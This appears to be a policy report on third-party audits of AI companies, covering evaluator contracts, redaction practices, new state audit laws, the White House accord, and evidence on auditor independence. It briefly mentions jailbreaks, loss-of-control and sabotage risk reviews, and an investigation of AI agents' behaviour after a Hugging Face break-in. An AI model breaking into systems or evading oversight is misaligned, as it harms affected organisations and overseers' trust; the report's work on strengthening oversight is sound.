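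Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually negotiate contracts with auditors and other invited assessors one at a time, and that the public rarely sees these contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from several. Under one, assessors may use their results for non-commercial research but must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. One excerpt also classes the assessor's own work product and the contract's terms as confidential, so an assessor can't freely tell readers what it agreed to. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular published after such a review.

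One definition in the excerpts makes results about a model confidential if OpenAI hasn't released the model by the date when the assessor wants to publish. An assessor who finds a modest problem can therefore seek approval to publish once the model is out. But if the findings are so bad that OpenAI never releases the model, they stay confidential, even though they are the most important findings an assessor could have. Another, more generous excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on the public version of a model. OpenAI has since agreed to better terms with Transluce.

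A company can also influence a report by controlling the assessor's notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) accepts non-disclosure agreements and limits on taking copies off-site, but warns that too much company control over notes and records could undermine an assessment's independence or credibility. An evaluator who has to leave the notes behind will struggle to defend a disputed finding months later. One option in the paper is for a third party to hold the notes in escrow.

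Monitors who use ordinary accounts have no inside access, but they can publish what and when they like, subject to defamation law and the risk of losing their accounts. Evaluators who have inside access at other companies sometimes work this way too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists February and March 2025 evaluations of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as having no company involvement.

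### What should stay secret

Some secrecy is justified. A working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons is dangerous no matter who has it, and readers don't need the prompt to understand that the filter failed. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers train models on text from the internet. A published question may end up in the training data, and the next model may answer it from memory.

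SecureBio guards against this by keeping some tasks entirely private and comparing models' scores on them with their scores on the others. It gives developers only summary statistics, so they can't work on particular questions. Its evaluations also contain canary strings, unique markers that make leaked text easier to find. A bias monitor could similarly publish half of its prompts and keep the rest for next year. If the gap then closes only on the published half, the company has probably trained its model for the test.

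The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises the exceptions as sensitive details, such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks and insights into jailbreaks.

Dangerous details are usually a small part of a report, and a company can remove them without hiding the conclusion. Non-disclosure agreements often go much further, and can stop testers from publishing findings that would endanger nobody. Readers see only the reports that companies approved and can't tell how many others were withheld, so the public record probably makes AI systems look safer than they are. Other developers don't hear about flaws that their own models may share, other testers spend money finding the same flaws again, and the testers who found them first get no credit.

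Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company and product are affected and when the deadline expires. This reveals that a flaw exists without giving attackers much help. AI companies could let assessors do the same, which would at least show how many findings were never published. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that the field still needed protocols for sharing findings while protecting proprietary information.

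### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators, released a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025 so that its members wouldn't have to argue for the same basic terms in every contract. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as covering the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains its compliance under five headings: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

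SecureBio asks for a version of the model without safety filters and says in its public report if its access was inadequate. It discloses who paid and refuses funding that depends on the results. It also chooses its own methods and writes its own report. The developer sees the report before publication and may point out confidential business information for redaction, but it may not redact results to hide poor performance. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

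SecureBio has publicly adopted AEF-1, and METR staff contributed to it. Transluce's launch event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, also lists speakers from the research organisation RAND and the auditing institute AVERI. Getting every client to accept AEF-1 is harder than helping to launch it, because it is a commitment by evaluators. An AI company that dislikes its terms can look for an evaluator who hasn't adopted it.

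### Redactions that an outsider has checked

Even METR, one of the best-known evaluators, accepted a company veto in the spring of 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could request redactions or block publication. Anthropic did neither, although the review was unflattering. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and had said that none of them thought the model met the threshold for concern, but one of them had never directly answered the question.

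METR began the review on March 6 and published it on May 8. It released one version about Anthropic's report as it stood and another that allowed for the corrections it expected. METR recommends the original, which is a good way to preserve credit because the updated version mentions the miscounted answer only in a footnote and an appendix. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if METR had never published it. METR wants companies' future publication reviews to cover only redactions.

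Outside reviewers can check a company's redactions, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version but showed METR the full text, and METR's March 2026 review covers the redactions as well as Anthropic's argument. Readers can't see the passages, but they don't have to rely on Anthropic alone to judge whether the cuts were reasonable. This kind of review doesn't cover evidence that a company never put in its report. The section on automated research drew heavily on non-public evidence, some of which Anthropic only summarised, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out.

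METR removed the companies' veto over publication for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval. They could still redact or anonymise their non-public information. In a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report, METR said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR opened its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) with a similar statement, after three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

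Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what is important. METR concedes that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report, and that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to stay on good terms with the companies.

The agreement's weakest term let any company leave silently before it approved the use of its non-public information. A fifth company could have read METR's private report on it, disliked the findings and quit without the public knowing. METR could prevent this next time by naming the participants at the start.

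## How the market for paid AI audits works

METR negotiated the terms of each of its 2026 reviews separately, and most outside assessments of AI companies have worked that way so far. Demand is about to grow because six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and Illinois will require the largest developers to get an audit every year from 2028.

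### One audit, from contract to published summary

AI audits have no standard procedure yet, but a hypothetical example shows the likely steps. A chatbot company says publicly that it warns parents within 15 minutes when a conversation on their teenager's linked account turns to suicide. It hires an auditor to check the claim for an agreed fee. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for this stage, because a company that writes its own terms can keep looking until it finds an auditor who accepts them.

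The contract sets the audit's scope, and a company can pass a narrow audit despite serious failures. If the auditor only has to confirm that the company sends an email whenever its software flags a conversation, the company could pass even if the software misses half the conversations it should flag. Brundage and colleagues therefore think auditors should choose their own measures and adjust the scope when they find something unexpected. They would probably accept parental warnings as a proper subject for an audit, since the risks they list include misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and AI systems that facilitate self-harm.

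The two sides also have to agree on access. This auditor would want the software's settings in each country, the log of warnings sent, records of the decision to launch, and interviews with the people who made it. If some of this is too sensitive to hand over, the company can show it to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a stricter non-disclosure agreement. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed minimum terms for compulsory evaluations of advanced models. The evaluator would see the evaluated company's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models, and get reasonable answers to relevant questions. These terms appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill, *SB 813* (2026).

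The auditor can easily test whether the warning emails go out by picking flagged conversations from the log and looking for the matching emails. Conversations that the software missed are harder to find because they never reached the log. To estimate how many it misses, the auditor could stage 300 conversations about suicide from test accounts that the company can't identify. If all 300 lead to a warning, the auditor can be 95% confident that the software misses no more than about 1% of such conversations. A company with 10,000 of them a month could still be missing up to about 100, and the estimate holds only for the countries, languages and kinds of conversation that the auditor staged.

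The company then reads a draft. Brundage and colleagues say it should have a structured chance to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions.

Starting in 2029, a California law, AB 1405, will set what some audit reports must contain. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give the company a report that states the scope and results, suggests remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate, and includes a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The report must also list anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in evidence or access. That list would be the most useful part for outsiders, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report. The auditor must keep the documents that support the results for at least ten years, which would be difficult under a contract that requires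 auditors to leave their notes with the company.

Illinois will require a summary and a redacted version of the audit report to be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to an overview of the law by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. Anthropic's proposal goes further, because the evaluator would publish its own review of the company's risk report, stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with any of the main claims. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely, including about how the company had behaved during the review.

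Since audit findings go out of date, Brundage and colleagues recommend regular in-depth reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automated checks in between. In the invented example, launching the parental warnings in another country should trigger a new check.

### How much an audit can prove

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4, which differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without verifying.

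AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues call it the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI (the most capable systems). At this level, an auditor of the parental warnings could conclude that the version tested in October sent nearly all the warnings it should have, but the auditor would be assuming that the company had described that version honestly and was using it in every country.

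At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company. After reading the launch records and questioning the staff, the auditor could add that the company's launch procedure would probably detect if the warnings had failed in a country. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

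Nobody can yet do an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-3, the auditor would make even fewer assumptions and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, so the conclusion might extend to every product that teenagers use. AAL-4 would involve continuous verification and let an auditor rule out any deception large enough to matter. Only at that level could the auditor say that the company hadn't doctored its logs or given the test accounts a better-behaved chatbot than the public gets.

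An audit report in 2027 can therefore provide little evidence about a company determined to mislead its auditor. Auditors can still catch honest mistakes, and the missing parental warnings in Canada and the United States may well have been one.

### Who can do the work

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that there were a few hundred specialised staff. There appears to be no newer count, but the engagements announced since then have been small. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI, for example, has six people.

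A team of six working for four months does two person-years of work. Audits of that size at all six companies in the White House accord would take 12 person-years, which a few hundred specialists could supply. But most of them already have other work, and the audits would need more people if they covered whole companies or ran all year. Independence rules shrink the pool further. Under AB 1405, an auditor can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. A specialist who has just left OpenAI's safety team therefore couldn't audit it, despite being among the people best qualified to do so.

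The possible suppliers have different strengths. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio know the most about how models behave, but they are small, and some of them refuse fees. Security firms such as Irregular are used to handling secrets and are good at finding out whether an attacker could steal or misuse a model, but they have less reason to know whether a chatbot is good for teenagers.

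Accounting firms have far more staff, and know how to sample records, document their work and sign an opinion that other people will rely on, but they would have to hire or borrow most of the AI expertise. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to work much like accounting firms, and argues that they would stake their reputations on each opinion. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. Andersen's reputation didn't stop it from approving those accounts, so the example is less reassuring than the Coalition intends.

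AB 1405 makes it fairly easy for accountants to enter the market. Licensed accountants count as meeting the law's independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation.

Government institutes such as UK AISI also test advanced models, but they work for their governments and don't sell audits. They are better placed than private firms to test for dangers that involve classified information. Companies in related businesses may also start selling audits. Brundage's co-authors included staff from the AI Underwriting Company and from UL Solutions, which tests and certifies consumer products.

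The most likely arrangement is for a large firm to sign the report and several small ones to do the specialised testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia because few organisations have expertise in all four of AI evaluation, safety, security and governance.

### Where the demand comes from

Companies can buy audits to reassure customers, investors and insurers, but most new demand now comes from laws and political promises. The table shows the main US measures as of early December 2026.

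| Measure | Status | What it does | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to get an independent audit every year | In force January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 9, 2026 | Sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations | In force January 1, 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 9, 2026 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered people from certain audits | Register and ban from January 1, 2029 |
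| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | Directs a state commission to recommend a licensing law for verification organisations | Possible bill in early 2027 |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary | Commits six companies to internal controls, an external auditor and board oversight | Auditor by December 31, 2026; board review by January 31, 2027 |

Only Illinois requires a company to get an audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and that the other two don't require audits. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and up to $3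 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company above the threshold, the maximum first penalty is only about 0.2% of revenue, so fear that the attorney general will announce a violation may do more to make companies comply.

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework has to cover, including how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems from attack and uses its models internally, but the law leaves developers a good deal of freedom over how strict to be. A company that promises little will therefore find it easier to pass than one that promises a lot, and an auditor could report full compliance with a weak framework.

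MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois, California and New York laws focus on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The audits Illinois will require are therefore unlikely to cover a chatbot's parental warnings or its advice to women who want to start a business. Consumer groups will still have to test for these problems themselves.

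MultiState also notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half from the law's signing to build expertise. California has reason to want the same expertise, since its 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them. Ziosi (2026) concludes in *Trust but Verify* that the state will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The EU's Code of Practice also creates some demand by requiring independent evaluators.

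The industry is divided over compulsory audits. In 2024 Anthropic favoured developing a testing regime gradually and expected some form of it to become law eventually. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified third parties to test powerful models for four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, regulators would block or reverse the release of a model that fell short, as they can with an unsafe aeroplane. Several technology trade associations opposed SB 813, which is much milder than Amodei's proposal. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed an earlier version of AB 1405.

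### What the White House accord leaves open

The accord is the most immediate source of demand for paid audits. Donald Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. The company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks the controls, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

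The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. The White House's statement, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gave each company until December 31 to create an internal safety team and "hire an external auditor". The companies also agreed to announce, by the same date, a process for introducing the controls, and to have minimum internal standards for them by January 31, 2027. Their promise about the board committee is weaker, as each company "will aim" to have it meet by January 31. Semafor, which first reported the dates, said the meeting "adds heft" to what it called a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

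A company could keep all these promises without finishing an audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is a deadline for appointing the auditors but not for their work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there are no clear penalties for missing a deadline and no definition of the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor. The published commitments also don't specify what makes an auditor independent, how much access the auditor gets, or whether the public will see any findings.

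The meaning of "auditor" is also uncertain. The September text would allow an "evaluator", so OpenAI might argue that its existing arrangements with METR or Transluce already satisfy it. The December statement mentions only an auditor and says the companies will "hire" one, an odd word for Transluce, which takes no fee from OpenAI. The companies had four weeks to appoint an auditor after agreeing the date. That is hardly enough time to run an open competition and negotiate access, so they will probably choose organisations they already know.

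Under the accord, auditors are to determine whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An AAL-1 audit of one model wouldn't show this, because it depends on how the company runs its systems and responds to alarms. Auditors would need something closer to AAL-2, which is above current practice.

The task force has little power to insist on a thorough audit. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), and Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that lied about its audit could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive claims to consumers. But a company that hired a weak auditor and said so would be fairly safe. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes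 a line from the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

### Private verifiers with a public licence

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that a government licenses or recognises to check AI systems against set standards. Governments already use private bodies this way in other fields, such as accredited laboratories that test electrical goods. The government decides who may do the checking and can withdraw its recognition, but it doesn't need enough engineers to inspect every product itself.

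Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, sponsored SB 813. The version that reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2026 would have created a state commission to write a minimum standard, for testing whether a system met California law, and an advanced standard, for testing whether it went substantially beyond the minimum. Ordinary registered auditors could check compliance. IVOs, which the committee called "effectively super-auditors", would assess systems against the advanced standard. The commission would set the criteria for recognising auditors as IVOs.

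The enacted law is more modest and does not require developers to use an IVO. Its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a "voluntary flexible framework" under the Government Operations Agency, with requirements for IVOs' expertise, methods and independence. The agency will convene working groups to help identify safety standards.

Supporters originally offered developers a legal reason to take part. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026), which summarises an earlier version, describes a legal presumption that could protect the developer of a certified model in a civil case. Suppose a family sued a chatbot company for never warning them about their child's conversations. Such a presumption would normally let the court assume that a certified company had taken reasonable care, unless the family showed otherwise.

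Neither the committee's detailed summary of the July version nor McNerney's description of the enacted law includes this presumption. A developer that opts in therefore seems to get a favourable assessment to show customers and insurers, but no special protection in court. It could still offer the assessment as evidence that it had been careful. Under the July version, failing to meet one of the new standards would not by itself make a company liable.

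There is a reasonable case for offering audited companies some legal protection. A voluntary audit can produce a written list of a company's faults that an injured person's lawyer could use against it, so a cautious company may prefer not to ask for one. A promise of some protection would offset that risk, give companies a reason to meet a standard higher than the legal minimum, and make them more certain about what courts expect of them.

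But the protection would disadvantage people who had no part in the bargain. The family in the example already has to prove that the company was careless, and the company holds most of the evidence. A certificate would make their case harder even if the IVO had never tested the warnings in their country. Companies would also have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient IVO, because they would be buying legal protection as well as an opinion. If a state revives the idea, it should limit the protection to the version, country and risk that the IVO examined, and give injured people access to the full report.

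The wider argument is whether private bodies should have this role at all. McNerney says independent experts can adapt standards to a fast-changing technology, which is difficult to do by passing laws. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, called SB 813 and AB 1405 together a "thoughtful and durable framework". Adapting standards quickly is an advantage, but a voluntary scheme will mostly attract companies that expect to do well, and those that most need checking can stay away. Virginia could go further than California if it requires auditors to hold the licence, but HB 797 only asks the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the question and recommend legislation.

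### California's register and the unpaid monitor

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, not developers. By January 1, 2029, the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors, set an annual fee that covers no more than the agency's costs, and provide a way to report misconduct. Registered auditors must describe the standards they use and may not audit their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.

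Earlier drafts of the law barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or negotiating a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit, so they may start talks the day after it ends. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period both for auditors who join companies and for company staff who become auditors.

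From January 1, 2029, the law allows only registered auditors to sell, advertise or carry out what it calls a covered AI audit. Neither this ban nor the definition of a covered audit mentions payment. Because the ban covers carrying out audits as well as selling them, a monitor couldn't defend itself just by saying it worked for free.

A covered audit must also assess "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has put in place for an AI system and that are necessary for compliance with state law. The test that compares a chatbot's business advice to men and women examines the chatbot's answers, not a control the law requires, so it almost certainly isn't covered. A monitor's test is more likely to be covered if it examines a feature the law requires. For example, California's companion chatbot law requires operators to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.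 A monitor might use an ordinary account to send a companion chatbot messages expressing suicidal thoughts, then report that the operator was breaking the law.

A company's lawyer could argue that this was an unregistered audit. The word "internal" may describe only the controls, in which case "systems" could include a feature that any user can see. The lawyer would add that the monitor had assessed whether the feature complied with state law, which is the purpose of a covered audit.

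The monitor has the better argument. The law provides for AI auditors to register, and defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party". A consumer group that tests a chatbot on its own initiative doesn't fit that definition, so the lawyer's reading would forbid its work without clearly giving it a way to comply. The group's legal position would be weaker if a foundation or another charity had commissioned the test, because the lawyer could call that body the third party. A court would also consider free speech before deciding that people need the state's permission to question a public chatbot and publish its answers.

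AB 1405 probably doesn't apply to an unpaid monitor who uses an ordinary account, and its penalties support that reading. The agency can investigate registered auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general, but the law sets no specific penalty for someone who never registered. Other California laws might allow a lawsuit over an unlawful business practice, though it isn't clear that free testing by a charity is a business practice. Even so, a small group could have to pay a lawyer to answer a threatening letter.

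Unpaid evaluators with inside access are more likely to need to register. California already requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. If Transluce examined a company's internal controls to check whether it complied, the work would resemble a covered audit even without a fee. Registering shouldn't be very hard for an organisation like Transluce, which has staff and written methods.

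A volunteer group may not know that AB 1405 requires registration only for "covered" audits. The Transparency Coalition's account of the law leaves out that word and says that unregistered people are prohibited from conducting "an AI audit". The Government Operations Agency, which can issue regulations, could remove the doubt before 2029 by stating that tests using only public access don't require registration.

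## What happens when the audited company pays

As of December 2026, six AI companies are choosing external auditors under the White House accord, and each will presumably pay the one it picks. A company can get a better report than it deserves from an auditor it pays, even if the auditor doesn't lie.

Suppose a chatbot company wants an auditor to confirm that it warns parents promptly. The evidence is borderline, and any honest auditor has a 30% chance of being satisfied by it. If the company asks five auditors for their view before hiring one, and they judge independently, it has an 83% chance of finding at least one who is satisfied, without any of them doing anything wrong.

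The company can also insist on a narrow scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might then mistake a favourable report for a broader endorsement. However, Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and has a commercial interest in stricter rules.

An auditor who reports a serious failure could lose the company's future contracts. Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028, so this could mean losing many years of fees. AI companies can also refuse an evaluator access to their next model, which matters even to evaluators who take no fee. METR has already left some weaker criticisms out of a report, partly to stay on good terms with developers.

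Payment may also affect what an auditor sincerely believes. In 2002 Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to accept its accounts than those who imagined working for someone else. The auditors had no fee to gain because the client was imaginary, but they also weren't risking their reputations as they would in a real audit.

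### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company pays comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, which they report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

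The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
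- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports there with independent measurements. The auditors reported 7% of readings for particles in chimney gases as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors avoided making the plants look too clean by reporting 73% of their particle readings as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the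 auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

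Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator usually reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to serious punishment.

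The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant under the new system got all four. Central payment may account for most of the effect or very little of it. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, but the researchers didn't randomly withhold the bonuses from anyone, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the rise. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an auditor could have taken the extra money without reporting more accurately. They also doubt that repeat readings would have been enough if plants had still chosen their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would have kept winning business.

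### What carries over to AI

The method would carry over best to AI audits that produce a number. If an auditor reports that a chatbot's software always warns parents about conversations about suicide, a second team could stage another 100 such conversations. If the software missed 5% of them, the team would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one miss. The company would have to keep the same version running until the second team had finished.

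It is much harder to repeat an auditor's judgement that a company's launch procedure is sound. Two competent auditors could read the same records and disagree, so their disagreement wouldn't show that the first had been lenient. An accuracy bonus would then reward agreement, which auditors could achieve by all being equally cautious.

The markets differ too. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited plants in the study, and any of them could measure the same pollutants. Few organisations can audit an advanced AI model, and each would need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. An AI scheme would also need a regulator willing to act on the results. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, but the White House accord has no clear penalties.

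Cost is less of an obstacle. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300 per plant, though they stress that the estimate relies on strong assumptions. AI audits will cost far more than pollution audits, but paying for them from a central fund need not make the testing itself more expensive.

### Enron, credit ratings and the value of a good name

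Arthur Andersen's work for Enron is a counterexample to the usual defence of letting companies pay, which is that a large audit firm won't risk its reputation for one client. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron later cut the profits reported in accounts Andersen had approved by nearly $600 million. Early in 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Weeks later, Enron complained about an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its deals, and Andersen took him off the account. The firm collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents.

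Enron doesn't show how often fees bias auditors, because Andersen's rivals were also paid by the companies they audited and most of their audits didn't end in scandal. Credit ratings are a better test because two agencies often rate the same bond. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged only investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did during those years, and that the gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers. Duflo and colleagues cite a later study by Strobl and Xia, which found a wider gap between an issuer-paid agency's ratings and an investor-paid agency's where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

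By 2006 Moody's was giving its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that got the rating that year, according to the US government's inquiry into the financial crisis. This was partly because nearly everyone misjudged house prices. But Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged a complex type of debt security more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team, which suggests the agency could have done better with what it knew.

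The record of financial auditors is more encouraging. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied struggling American companies and found that auditors who earned more from a client for non-audit services were no less likely to warn that it might fail. They thought fear of lawsuits and of a damaged reputation kept auditors honest. Reputation seems to matter even in Japan, where lawsuits are rare. About a quarter of the audit firm ChuoAoyama's clients left in 2006 after an accounting fraud at Kanebo, a cosmetics company it audited. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

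But reputation and lawsuits keep auditors careful only if someone eventually finds their mistakes. When a financial audit misses a company's money problems, creditors notice once the company can't pay them. A chatbot that misses one dangerous conversation in 20 may do so for years before anyone traces the problem to a careless audit. Many AI auditors are also too new to have much of a reputation to protect.

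### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial AI systems. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tools for race and sex bias, and must publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

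For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices telling applicants about the tools. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law by publishing no audit. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. A missing report may mean that an employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Outsiders can't tell which, and the study calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

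The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the students' study took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

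An employer that can hide a bad audit doesn't need to pressure the auditor. Hiding the audit may also save money, because the maximum city fine for a year without a published audit appears to be $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

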